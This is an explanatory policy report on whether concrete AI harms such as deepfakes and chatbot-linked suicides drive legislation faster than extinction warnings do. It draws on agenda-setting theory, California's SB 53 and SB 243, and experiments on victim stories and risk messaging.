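# Concrete harm stories and catastrophe warnings as drivers of AI legislation

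## What is being compared, and how could one tell which works?

People who want governments to regulate artificial intelligence (AI) have argued for it on two grounds. Some point to harm that has already happened, such as fake sexual images of real people, a phone call imitating President Biden's voice, and teenagers who killed themselves after long exchanges with chatbots. Others warn of harm that has not happened yet, up to human extinction. People in AI policy often claim that incidents lead to laws sooner than warnings do. This is a causal claim about politics, and a person could accept it while still thinking extinction is by far the more serious problem.

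### The warnings and the incidents

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, released the best-known warning, the one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*, on May 30, 2023. Its signatories call for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023) reported that more than 350 executives, researchers and engineers had signed by that day. They included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and the chief executives of three leading AI companies, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. Bill Gates and Congressman Ted Lieu also signed. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not.

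The sentence proposes no law, agency or deadline. Its stated purpose was to make severe risks easier to talk about and to let experts see how many others took them seriously. It is therefore a different kind of political act from a campaign for a particular bill. Its organisers also did not set it against present harms. In the press release, they called for action on the damage AI was already doing, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed misinformation and malicious use among the immediate risks.

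An incident-led campaign starts from an event with a date, often with a named victim, and usually asks for one specific rule. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* (2026) argues that the first societal harms of language models were teenage suicides, not the biological attacks or autonomous cyberattacks that safety researchers had focused on. The think tank adds that very few incidents provoke public outcry as readily as harm to children.

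### Variants of the claim

People use the same slogan for several related arguments, and evidence for one is not always evidence for the others. In Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*, the researcher Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender urge regulators to attend to wrongful arrests, surveillance and deepfake pornography and to ignore talk of extinction, which they regard as a fantasy that serves AI companies. Their advice is about what deserves regulation, and its merit does not depend on how quickly legislatures act.

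In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, a technology founder new to the field takes catastrophic risk seriously but thinks extinction is the message least likely to make people sign petitions or change their votes, and that harms close to home work better. The founder also contends that a law passed in response to one harm can later be expanded to cover others, but concedes that the least proven part of the case is whether such laws would be useful for the most advanced AI.

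Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks* expresses a similar hope. If legislators required companies to test products before children used them, the same testing might catch a model that could help build weapons. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, told the publication he worried instead about "a patchwork of different laws" that pull companies in different directions. Leicht is more doubtful still, arguing in *AI & Child Safety* that age limits and content gates rarely work, but that child-safety rules do effectively shift blame, sometimes onto parents.

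Lawfare's *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground* quotes a Big Tech executive who wanted no regulation until "some meaningful harm" was happening. The executive agrees with Hanna and Bender that real harm should come first, but they want nearly opposite outcomes.

### The terms

This report mainly compares two kinds of AI law. A harm-specific law targets one identified injury from AI. A frontier-risk law puts duties on the developers of the most capable general models in order to prevent a catastrophe.

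A deepfake is a realistic image, video or audio recording, made or altered with AI, that shows a person doing or saying something they did not. The European Union's AI Act, as quoted by the law firm Freshfields, uses a wider definition that also covers objects, places and events.

A companion chatbot is one that people use, or a company designs, to simulate friendship, romance or emotional support. California's SB 243 of 2025 (LegiScan, *Companion chatbots*, 2025) defines the term by what the system can do. The system must give adaptive, human-like responses and be "capable of meeting a user’s social needs". The law exempts customer-service bots, some video-game characters and simple voice assistants. Under this wording, a general-purpose chatbot could qualify even if its maker never sold it as a companion.

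For the most advanced systems, the clearest definitions are in another California law of the same year, SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A frontier model is a general AI model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and the total includes any later fine-tuning. The heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things:

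- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carried out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
- escaped the control of its developer or user.

This threshold is far below extinction. A legislator can vote for a frontier-risk law without believing that AI might kill everyone, so the passage of such a law is weak evidence that the extinction argument persuaded anyone. The definition also requires a "single incident", so fifty-one suicides in separate households would not meet it, even if the same chatbot had contributed to each. The legal categories separate concrete harms from catastrophes more sharply than campaigners do.

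Preemption means that federal law displaces state law. The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) traces it to the Constitution's Supremacy Clause and describes two forms. Congress can write preemption into a statute, or courts can infer it because federal rules leave no room for state ones or because the state law conflicts with federal law or obstructs its aims. States have passed most American AI laws, so a single act of Congress could undo many of them.

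### How a bill becomes law, and where it stops

Many AI bills stalled partway through the legislative process. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to the Legislative Process in the U.S. Congress* (2025), each chamber of Congress normally refers introduced bills to the committee responsible for their subject. The committee's chair decides which bills get a hearing, where witnesses speak, or a markup, where members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. Committees receive far more bills than they can examine in detail.

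A bill that clears its committee becomes eligible for a floor vote, but many never get one. In the House, the majority party's leaders largely decide which bills do. The House handles most of the bills it considers under a fast procedure that allows 40 minutes of debate and no floor amendments but requires a two-thirds majority. The Senate can take up a bill at once if no senator objects. If one does, supporters usually need 60 of the 100 votes to end debate. Both chambers must then agree to identical text, and the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. If a bill is unfinished when the two-year Congress ends, it lapses and its sponsors have to start again.

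These rules favour bills that face little opposition. A bill may pass quickly because its cause is urgent or because no one thought it worth blocking, and the dates will look the same in both cases.

State bills follow a similar path, with a governor in place of the president, but state calendars vary a good deal. Montana, Nevada, North Dakota and Texas hold no regular session in 2026 because their legislatures meet every other year, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke's *Key Takeaways on Proposed State AI and Privacy Laws* (2026). If an incident happens just after a session closes, a response can take a long time, however angry the public is. *AI Watermarking* (2026), a study of 43 bills and laws on labelling AI-generated content, found that only seven had become law. Most of the bills that failed did so because the session ended while they were still pending.

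### Three ways to measure speed

Speed can be measured over three intervals. The first runs from the incident or warning to the day a president or governor signs the law, and is closest to what people mean when they say that incidents work faster. The second runs from the first bill to the signature, and measures how quickly a legislature handles a proposal. The third, which can be long, runs from the signature to the day a duty under the law takes effect. For example, California's governor signed SB 243 on October 13, 2025, but chatbot operators need not begin their annual reports to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention until July 1, 2027.

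Whether scandals or warnings seem to lead to laws faster can depend on where the count starts. Suppose a legislator first proposes a deepfake ban in year 1, a scandal breaks in year 4, and the ban becomes law in year 5. Suppose also that scientists warn about frontier AI risks in year 2, a legislator introduces a bill in response in year 4, and the bill becomes law in year 5. The deepfake ban took one year from the scandal, while the frontier-risk law took three years from the warning. But the ban took four years from its first bill, and the frontier-risk law took one.

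In real cases, the start date is often open to choice. AGORA dates the proposal of SB 53 to January 7, 2025 and its enactment to September 29, under nine months later. But an analysis for the California State Assembly places the bill after SB 1047, an earlier frontier-risk bill that the governor had vetoed, and counting from SB 1047 gives a longer time. Warnings are harder to date than incidents. Scientists had worried in public about extinction from AI well before the one-sentence statement of May 2023, so that statement is more a convenient starting point than a natural one. Incidents are difficult because there are so many. Someone who starts with an enacted law and looks back for its trigger will usually find a recent scandal, but will miss the scandals that no law followed.

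A bill still in committee has no end date, and leaving it out of an average also makes its category look quicker than it is. A fair comparison would include the bills in both categories that have not passed and record how long each has been pending.

Political scientists also measure how quickly policies spread among the states. *Building a Better Speed Trap* (2016) proposed treating adoption speed as a continuous quantity, whereas earlier work had often sorted policies into fast and slow. This approach suits harm-specific laws, which dozens of states may copy, but is less useful for frontier-risk laws while only a handful exist.

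### What else differs between the bills

Even a clear difference in speed between harm-specific and frontier-risk bills would not show that the incident caused it, because the bills differ in at least four other ways, any of which could affect how fast they move.

The most obvious difference is probably whether a legal template already exists. A legislature that already punishes the sharing of intimate photographs without consent can add faked ones with a short amendment. Curl and Rozenshtein (2026), in *Mapping AI Policy*, make the same point about privacy, where states have spent years building frameworks they can now adapt to AI. SB 53, by contrast, had to create its own reporting system for dangerous incidents. It did have a template of a kind in the safety frameworks that, according to its findings, the major developers were already publishing voluntarily.

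Costs to industry also differ. A law that makes it a crime for individuals to share fake images costs AI developers almost nothing. SB 243 costs more because it requires, among other things, reminding known minors at least every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Compulsory outside audits would cost even more.

The cost of a bill only partly explains the organised opposition to it. According to analyses for the California State Assembly, the trade groups TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed an early version of SB 243, the child-safety bill, but took a milder position on SB 53, the frontier AI bill, opposing it unless its author amended it. Anthropic supported SB 53. So both bills faced industry opposition, and the industry was divided on SB 53.

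The scope of the duty may matter most. *Five trends in the new state AI legislative session*, from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, describes a general move in 2026 from broad AI bills to targeted ones on separate harms. If narrow bills pass more easily whatever inspired them, and incidents tend to inspire narrow bills, incidents will appear to speed up lawmaking even if the bills pass faster only because they are narrow. *Building a Better Speed Trap* found that a policy's complexity and the public attention it attracts jointly affect how fast states adopt it. A replication, *Policy Diffusion Speed*, found that complexity pushes the effect of attention in a negative direction, although the results varied substantially between datasets. On that evidence, a complicated frontier-risk law might gain little speed even from a famous disaster.

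The useful comparisons hold some of these things constant. SB 53 and SB 243 went through the same legislature in the same year, and the same governor signed them two weeks apart. Bills that break the usual pattern are also informative. *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (Brennen, 2026) reports that Connecticut passed only one narrow piece of the frontier model laws in 2026, protection for whistleblowers at AI developers. Conversely, Transformer notes that California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a child-safety bill on chatbots, saying it was too broad. Both examples suggest that scope has an effect of its own, though two cases cannot show how large it is.

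### Counting laws and weighing them

Totals of AI laws appear often in this debate, but they are less reliable than they look. For 2025, Curl and Rozenshtein give almost 150 enacted state laws out of more than 1,200 bills, while Brennen, who directs a technology policy center at New York University, counts 159. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) had already counted 219 by September, more than either full-year total, so the counters evidently disagree about what an AI law is.

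Many of these laws also impose no requirements on AI companies. The Institute for Family Studies' *Patchwork or Consensus* found that 12 percent of the AI bills in 2025 state sessions became law, and that 81 percent of those laws contained no mandates for private AI companies. Only 26 of the laws regulated such companies directly. The former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler, in *Mythbusting the supposed “1,000+ AI state bills that would hobble innovation”*, judged that roughly 40 percent of the bills in one widely quoted count were not really about AI. He would be surprised if more than about 40 proposals a year mattered for frontier development.

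Legislators can also pass many laws on a subject simply because they introduce many bills on it. Early in 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* was tracking 98 chatbot bills in 34 states. By July 1, on Brennen's count, legislators had introduced more than 100 bills on companion chatbots and enacted 14. With some sessions still open, that was under 14 percent, close to the 12 percent for AI bills of every kind the year before. Chatbots had become a very popular subject with legislators, but it is not clear that any single bill had much better odds of passing.

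A law's weight depends on whom it binds, what it makes them do that they weren't already doing, and what happens if they refuse, so counting laws can mislead. Fourteen chatbot laws in fourteen states may largely repeat one another, and Brennen notes that most of the 2026 ones build on the laws California and New York passed in 2025. California's frontier-risk law, SB 53, can reach most of the companies that matter, because few train models above 10^26 operations and nearly all of those do business in the state. But SB 53 also made a legal duty of much that the largest developers already did by choice, so its weight depends on how much it changes their conduct, which can't be determined from the text of the statute.

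## Why might an incident open the way to a law when a warning does not?

Political scientists have asked for half a century why governments act on some problems and neglect others that are equally bad or worse. Two American works shaped much of their thinking about sudden events: a 1972 article by the economist Anthony Downs, and John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist at North Carolina State University, later defined one of Kingdon's looser ideas, the focusing event, precisely enough that researchers could count such events. All three wrote about older subjects such as pollution, transport and oil spills, so applying their theories to AI takes some inference.

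### Kingdon's three streams

Kingdon, who interviewed people working on health and transport policy, thought that noticing problems, looking for solutions and choosing one were separate activities that could happen in any order. In the textbook picture of policymaking, officials do them in sequence and choose the best solution. Kingdon borrowed from the "garbage can" model of organisations. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) explains that this model treats problems, solutions, participants and occasions for decision as independent things that combine unpredictably. Kingdon's version, the multiple streams framework, has three streams.

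The problem stream consists of conditions that policymakers have come to see as theirs to fix. A condition can enter it through complaints about an existing programme, a worsening statistic such as the crime rate, or a dramatic event. The policy stream consists of proposals. According to Brookings, the strongest are carefully worked out, technically viable and easy to implement. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests, which together make officials willing or unwilling to act.

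A policy window is the short period when all three favour the same measure. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) stress that a window does not guarantee a result and that most close unused. Attention often moves to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist beforehand. The theory therefore gives an important role to policy entrepreneurs, the officials or outsiders who promote a proposal. Kingdon, quoted in Power to Persuade's *Tips for policy success*, described them as people who "lie in wait" for a problem to which they can attach their solution.

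Suppose that students at a high school use an app to make fake nude images of their classmates. The police tell the parents they cannot charge anyone because the state's law covers only real photographs. The problem stream now contains a gap in the criminal code that legislators can close. In the policy stream, a victims' group already has a short amendment, copied from a neighbouring state, that adds AI-generated images to the existing offence. In the politics stream, the legislature is in session, both parties want to protect teenagers, and no company stands to lose much. The group's lobbyist, the policy entrepreneur here, brings the parents and the amendment to a committee chair, and the bill passes that spring. If the session had closed a week earlier, or nobody had drafted an amendment, the same scandal might have produced only a hearing.

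The 2023 statement on extinction entered only the problem stream, because it proposed no law. Commons Library, a collection of resources for campaigners, includes advice based on Kingdon that spending money only on defining a problem is less likely to succeed than spending it on linking the problem to a proposal. On this view, a warning can lead to a law without a disaster if someone supplies a workable bill and the politics are favourable. When California legislators wrote SB 53, the state's frontier-risk law, they could learn from an earlier bill that had been vetoed and copy companies' voluntary practices.

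### What makes an event a focusing event

Kingdon observed that problems often need a push before officials notice them. He called three kinds of push "focusing events": a crisis or disaster, a symbol that catches on, and a policymaker's personal experience. His examples of such symbols included the CAT scanner, which came to stand for the rising cost of medicine.

In *Focusing Events, Ambiguity, and Time*, a conference paper that revises his earlier theory, Birkland (2019) proposed keeping only the crisis or disaster, because the other two have no definite time and place. On his definition, the event must be sudden and rare, and it must do harm or suggest that greater harm could follow. It must also affect a particular community, which may be a place or a group with a common interest, and the public and policymakers must learn of it at about the same time. He calls such an event a *potential*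 focusing event, since its effect on the agenda becomes clear only later.

The table applies these criteria to two AI incidents and a forecast of catastrophe. The robocall played New Hampshire voters a recorded message in a copy of President Biden's voice before the state's January 2024 primary.

| Criterion | The Biden robocall | A suicide linked to a chatbot | A forecast of AI catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
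| Sudden | Yes | Yes, though the public may hear of it months later through a lawsuit | No, experts have warned for years |
| Rare | Yes, at the time | Less so as cases accumulate | The catastrophe has never happened, and warnings of it are common |
| Harmful, or a sign of greater harm | Mainly a sign of greater harm | Yes | Nothing has happened yet |
| Affects a particular community | Voters in one state | A family and, by extension, parents of teenagers | Potentially everyone |
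| Public and policymakers learn together | Yes | Usually, once the press reports it | No, specialists know first and others learn gradually |

The extinction statement had a date and wide press coverage, as an incident might, but publishing it harmed no one. Birkland also notes that researchers usually reserve the term "focusing event" for events outside the control of the main political actors. He gives a protest rally as an example of something a group can plan for its own advantage. A group can plan an open letter in the same way, so opponents can dismiss it as a campaign more easily than they could a death.

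Birkland's criteria exclude forecasts of catastrophe, but a real event can meet the harm criterion mainly because of what it suggests might happen next. The robocall mattered more for the elections it seemed to threaten than for the votes it changed. A frontier model could cause a limited incident that has the same effect by making a catastrophe easier to imagine. LaCasse (2026) reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that politicians of both parties floated proposals after high-profile cyber incidents that year raised fears of developers losing control of their models.

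Deaths also get more attention when they happen all at once. A plane crash that kills many people gets more than a larger number of deaths in separate car accidents. Suicides linked to chatbots are more like the car accidents, because they happen separately. But Kingdon also thought that events close together in time could reinforce one another. His transport interviewees mentioned air accidents only in 1979, after a mid-air collision over San Diego in late 1978 and a DC-10 crash in Chicago the next year. Similarly, several lawsuits within a year make chatbot deaths look like the result of a product defect, when a single death might have looked like a family tragedy with many causes.

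### Which disasters changed the agenda

Birkland's comparison of two industrial accidents shows that an event's severity is only part of the explanation. After the Exxon Valdez oil spill in Alaska, environmental groups testified before Congress more often and named particular spills. Oil companies testified less often, discussed spills in general, and avoided linking the problem to the Exxon Valdez. Images of oiled animals in a supposedly pristine wilderness had made the accident very hard to defend.

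The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania partly melted a reactor's fuel, but it did no visible damage and, by all accounts, killed no one. Nuclear industry representatives were much more willing to testify about it. They argued that the plant's layers of backup systems had worked and that the accident was really a success. AI developers could make the same argument about an incident they contained, so a near miss with a frontier model may be weaker political evidence than its technical seriousness would suggest.

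Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, whose research Birkland cites, date the collapse of political support for nuclear power in the United States to 1974. That was five years before the accident at Three Mile Island, which many people believe ended the industry's growth. Crediting an AI law to a scandal therefore requires checking whether the law was already on its way.

The attacks of September 11, 2001 changed a great deal of policy, but not mainly because officials learned what had gone wrong. Congress passed the USA Patriot Act soon after the attacks, and the political right had wanted many of its provisions for years. The commission that investigated the attacks was not created until more than a year after them. In aviation security, the hijackers had exploited two obvious weaknesses, passenger screening and unlocked cockpit doors. Congress dealt with both, but lawmakers and experts also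 took up many older ideas, from bomb detection to checks on airport workers. Birkland concludes that the attacks widened the debate, whereas under his original theory they should have narrowed it.

School shootings had a similar effect on debate but much less effect on law. After the 1999 shooting at Columbine High School in Colorado, journalists and members of Congress blamed guns, video games, parents, communities and a lack of funding for prevention programmes. Congress enacted tougher penalties and more money for school security and violence prevention. The Constitution made it hard to restrict violent entertainment, Congress does not run schools, and the gun lobby blocked gun control. Legislators responding to a harmful chatbot conversation face some of the same limits, and may find it easier to punish a person's conduct or require a warning than to regulate what a system tells its users.

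### Downs and the decline of interest

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs, 1972) describes a five-stage "issue-attention cycle" in which public interest in a problem rises and then fades. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts may be alarmed, but the public takes little notice. In the second stage, often after dramatic events, people discover the problem and are enthusiastic about solving it quickly. In the third, they gradually realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices by people who benefit from the present arrangement. In the fourth, interest declines as some people become discouraged, others avoid a threatening subject and others get bored, and by then a newer issue is usually competing for attention. In the post-problem stage, the issue gets only occasional bursts of interest, though any agencies and programmes created at the peak tend to survive.

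Downs expected only some problems to follow this path, generally those with three features: a minority suffers much from the problem, the arrangements causing it benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it is not exciting enough to hold the public's attention by itself. Harm from companion chatbots seems to fit. Most users come to no serious harm, many value the product, companies earn money from it, and news coverage of any one case ends. His theory therefore implies that support for strict rules will weaken once people realise, for instance, that protecting children may require every adult to prove their age.

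Sexual deepfakes should be easier to legislate against. Criminalising them requires almost no sacrifice from people who do not make them, so legislators have few drawbacks to discover. Downs's theory gives a reason to expect two laws against specific harms to fare differently even when the incidents behind them are equally shocking.

Warnings about frontier models, by contrast, belong roughly in the pre-problem stage, when experts worry and most people do not, although Downs had in mind harms that already existed. AI companies and their trade groups also point out the costs of regulation as soon as a bill appears, so legislators may have to consider those costs without the burst of enthusiasm that a scandal provides.

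*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, a 1985 test of Downs's theory, offers some support for his account of timing. It found that changes to the organisation of government peaked during the height of public concern or just after it. The correlation does not show which came first in each case, since a new agency can also attract attention to its subject, but it does suggest that reformers have limited time. Groups opposed to change know this too, and Birkland describes how they can delay until the pressure to "do something" has eased.

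### What the theories predict for AI

The three theories imply that much the same sort of AI incident is likely to lead to a law. It visibly harms an identifiable group, it comes as a surprise, and someone has already drafted a remedy that does little harm to powerful interests. A forecast of human extinction meets hardly any of these conditions. A fake nude image of a schoolgirl meets them better than a biased hiring system, whose victims may never learn why an employer rejected them.

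None of the theories gives a precise delay between an incident and a law. Kingdon's implies that a law can follow within one legislative session if the text is ready, but may take years otherwise. Birkland originally looked for effects on the agenda in the two years after an event, but now accepts that some arrive and fade much sooner and others take longer. For Downs, the time limit is when the public starts to notice the costs, which could be weeks or years later.

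The theories predict laws that reuse existing proposals and familiar legal tools, even when these do not address the main cause of the harm. The 2025 record is consistent with this. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counted 67 new state laws restricting deepfakes, nearly half of the AI laws in its count. The move towards narrower bills in 2026 also fits the prediction.

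Neither fact shows that incidents were responsible, since narrow bills may pass more easily anyway. Fortune (2026) reported that state lawmakers turned to targeted bills after governors had vetoed or derailed broader ones, which explains the change without reference to a focusing event.

### Do the theories predict anything, or only explain it afterwards?

Birkland describes both his theory and Kingdon's as "entirely retrodictive", meaning that they explain events only after the fact. Nobody can say how much an event focused attention until its effects appear. He adds that scholars tend to study fields where disasters are common, and so may be choosing cases by the outcome they want to explain.

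The idea of a policy window can also be made to fit any outcome. If a law passes after a scandal, an analyst can say that a window opened, and if no law passes, that the politics were unfavourable or the window closed too soon. In *Kingdon à la Carte*, Howlett, McConnell and Perl argue more generally that scholars risk mistaking Kingdon's metaphor for a model, and that this can hold back testable theories.

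Researchers can reduce the problem by measuring attention separately from success. Birkland suggests counting bills introduced, witnesses called before Congress and news stories. A sharp rise in these counts would indicate a window whether or not a law followed. By that measure, the many state bills on companion chatbots in the first half of 2026 indicate a large window, although few of them had become law by July. The theory would then have to explain why only those few had passed, a much harder test than explaining the successes alone.

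Both theories can be tested. If Kingdon is right, a law passed soon after an incident should closely resemble bills filed before the incident. If Downs is right, the costly parts of chatbot bills should weaken as months pass, while criminal penalties for deepfakes, which cost little, should not. If legislators instead wrote demanding new rules from scratch after each scandal, that would be evidence against both theories.

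A correct forecast does not necessarily confirm a theory. MultiState expected state policy in 2026 to concentrate on chatbots and child safety, and the number of chatbot bills that year matched that forecast. But someone could have predicted the same thing from what legislators were already discussing, without any theory of policy windows or focusing events.

*Looking through a policy window* used the multiple streams framework to study how AI reached the US policy agenda, and noted that earlier researchers had rarely applied it to technology. *How new issues become polarized* (2025) examined how partisanship takes hold on a new issue, starting from the observation that early AI policymaking looked bipartisan. Partisanship matters to the politics stream because a proposal that both parties welcome one year may divide them the next. The paper combined survey answers from 129 state legislators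 in 44 states with four case studies of debates in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. All four case studies concern regulation that passed, so they are of limited help in explaining why other bills failed.

In the doctoral dissertation *Artificial Intelligence Policy under Uncertainty*, Kim studies a wider sample, AI-related bills across the 50 states from 2017 to 2025, and looks at where bills emerge, what they contain, and the institutions, politics and rhetoric behind them. A sample of bills is better than a list of enacted laws for testing whether incidents make passage more likely. Party may also matter independently of any incident. Heonuk Ha, whose research on Congress features in the Niskanen Center podcast episode *Making AI policy*, found Democrats more active on AI legislation and more positive about promoting the technology.

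The law review article *How Narratives Are Shaping AI Law and Policy* (2026) argues that policymakers, campaigners and the public make sense of an uncertain technology through familiar stories, and it discusses the old myth of creating artificial life or intelligence. Warnings of catastrophe can draw on that myth before any disaster happens, which complicates the contrast between incidents and warnings. The myth's role resembles that of the symbols Kingdon included among focusing events and Birkland removed. Birkland's narrower definition is easier to test, but it may miss some of warnings' influence.

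Neither the survey of legislators nor the dissertation was designed to follow AI incidents forward, including those that led to no law. An earlier field experiment, *Narratives and expert information in agenda‐setting*, avoided the problem of hindsight because the researchers registered their plan in advance. Working with an AI think tank, they emailed more than 7,300 state legislative offices, sending some a story, some expert information and some only background on the think tank. The experiment measured how offices responded to the emails, so it can test what gets a legislator's attention but not what gets a bill passed.

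## Do people respond more to a victim's story than to a warning of extinction?

One argument for leading with incidents is that people tend to give more help to one named person than to a statistical group, which psychologists call the identifiable-victim effect. A teenager's death might therefore move the public more than a warning of human extinction. But the classic experiments are about charity, and two recent attempts to replicate their results failed.

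### One victim or many

In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) paid people around a Pennsylvania university five dollars to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave each a letter asking them to donate to Save the Children. Some letters had a photograph and short description of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. In the first experiment, half of the 121 participants also read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to individuals than to statistics. The third experiment, with 159 people, included a letter that combined Rokia's story with the figures.

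| What participants read | Average gift, first experiment | Average gift, third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Rokia's story | $2.83 | $2.38 |
| Statistics | $1.17 | $1.14 |
| Rokia's story, after the lesson | $1.36 | Not tested |
| Statistics, after the lesson | $1.26 | Not tested |
| Rokia's story with statistics | Not tested | $1.43 |

A story about one hungry girl, Rokia, raised more than twice as much in donations as statistics about hunger did. Teaching people that they tend to give more to individual victims halved donations to Rokia without raising donations to the victims described by statistics. Adding the statistics to her story also cut donations sharply. A campaigner who follows a family's story with national statistics might therefore weaken the story's effect.

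Later studies suggest the effect is much smaller. A meta-analysis of 41 studies found an average correlation of 0.05, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The effect seemed reliable mainly for appeals with certain features, such as a photograph of a poor child who bore little responsibility for the problem, or a request for money. In *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024) then repeated *Sympathy and callousness* and found no support for the effect, estimating its size as zero to three decimal places.

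*Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect* (Majumder, Tai and colleagues, 2024) closely followed an experiment from Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect*, which had found the effect only for single victims. The researchers preregistered their plan before collecting data. The 2,003 American participants were no more willing to contribute to one identified person than to one unidentified person.

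Numbers may still matter when people are asked to support a law rather than make a donation. Research on "compassion fade" compares one sufferer with a large group in the same need, and *Helping one or helping many?*, which pooled 95 samples and 13,259 people, found a negative effect of group size. But a donation to Rokia might feed her, whereas a law comes too late for the person whose death prompted it. Some research has found that statistics about a whole problem win more support for policies to help people in need than stories about individuals do.

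### Victims in stories about AI

The forum post *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an honours thesis in which Tabi Ward tested whether a single victim's story raises concern about AI more than statistics do. Ward's team wrote pairs of short stories about risks such as facial recognition bias, deepfakes, harmful chatbots and the design of chemical weapons. One story in each pair followed a single victim, and the other described the scale of the problem with statistics. The 1,794 participants, from the United States, Britain and Australia, each read one story and rated their concern about AI before and after. Every story raised concern, and the single-victim stories raised it more.

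Participants also rated the single-victim stories as more vivid, and this explained the difference. The effect was small, however. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* reports a coefficient of 0.04 in absolute value for the effect through vividness, and no significant effect remained after accounting for vividness.

The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent designed by AI. It was the only hypothetical story, while the others came from news reports. Advocates can therefore tell a vivid story about a catastrophic risk without waiting for a real incident. Extinction is harder to present this way because everyone would be a victim, which makes it difficult to single out one person.

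### Do extinction warnings distract people?

Critics such as Hanna and Bender object that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that is already happening. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, which reports three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people from the online panel Prolific. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June.

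One group read five headlines, with opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that only their content would differ. Across the three studies, participants rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

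The existential headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first study they raised ratings of AI's capacity to cause such harms by 0.18 points, though the third study gave only weak support for this. In line with the critics' claim, people in the second study who read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. However, this difference narrowly missed significance after correction for the number of tests, and the third study did not reproduce it.

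Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so, regardless of which headlines they read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is surprising because existential harms could include human extinction.

*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, took the study as confirmation that one worry about AI does not usually crowd out another. In a University of Zurich release, Hoes said a little more cautiously that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. The experiments measured what individuals thought after reading a few headlines. A legislative committee has a fixed amount of hearing time, so time spent on extinction could leave less for chatbots, even if worrying about one does not make voters worry less about the other.

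### Tests of competing messages

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025 to find out which messages would make people act. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Each participant answered 15 questions. Each question showed four randomly selected messages, and the participant chose the most and least compelling as a reason to do something such as signing a petition or contacting a representative.

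Messages about jobs did best on average. Messages about children also did well, and their results varied less from message to message than those of any other theme. Existential risk came last overall, though it ranked fourth of six among 18- to 24-year-olds. Weapons of mass destruction had modest appeal, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest participants. The weapons result is relevant to frontier-risk laws, which define catastrophe as something closer to a weapon that kills a hundred people than to extinction.

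The test gives stronger evidence that concrete subjects persuade people than that victims' stories do. Mental health scored poorly, largely because of one message written as a personal story, in which a user said AI was a good therapist until it made them doubt what was real. Because the test ranks messages against each other, the message in last place was less persuasive than the others but may still have had some effect.

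Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies social movements, sought funding on Manifund to compare how different AI harms affect both people's intentions and their actions, such as signing a petition (*How to mobilize people on AI risk*). The technology founder's 2026 post on LessWrong reports results from the lab's randomised trial of 3,467 British adults that March. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. The 100 seems to be a reference point, so 14 probably does not mean that 14 percent of people were willing to act. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation.

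Extinction again scored lowest, but scores for the concrete harms also varied widely. Harm to relationships, the category closest to companion chatbots, scored much lower than environmental harm, although the trial did not separately test chatbots' effects on children.

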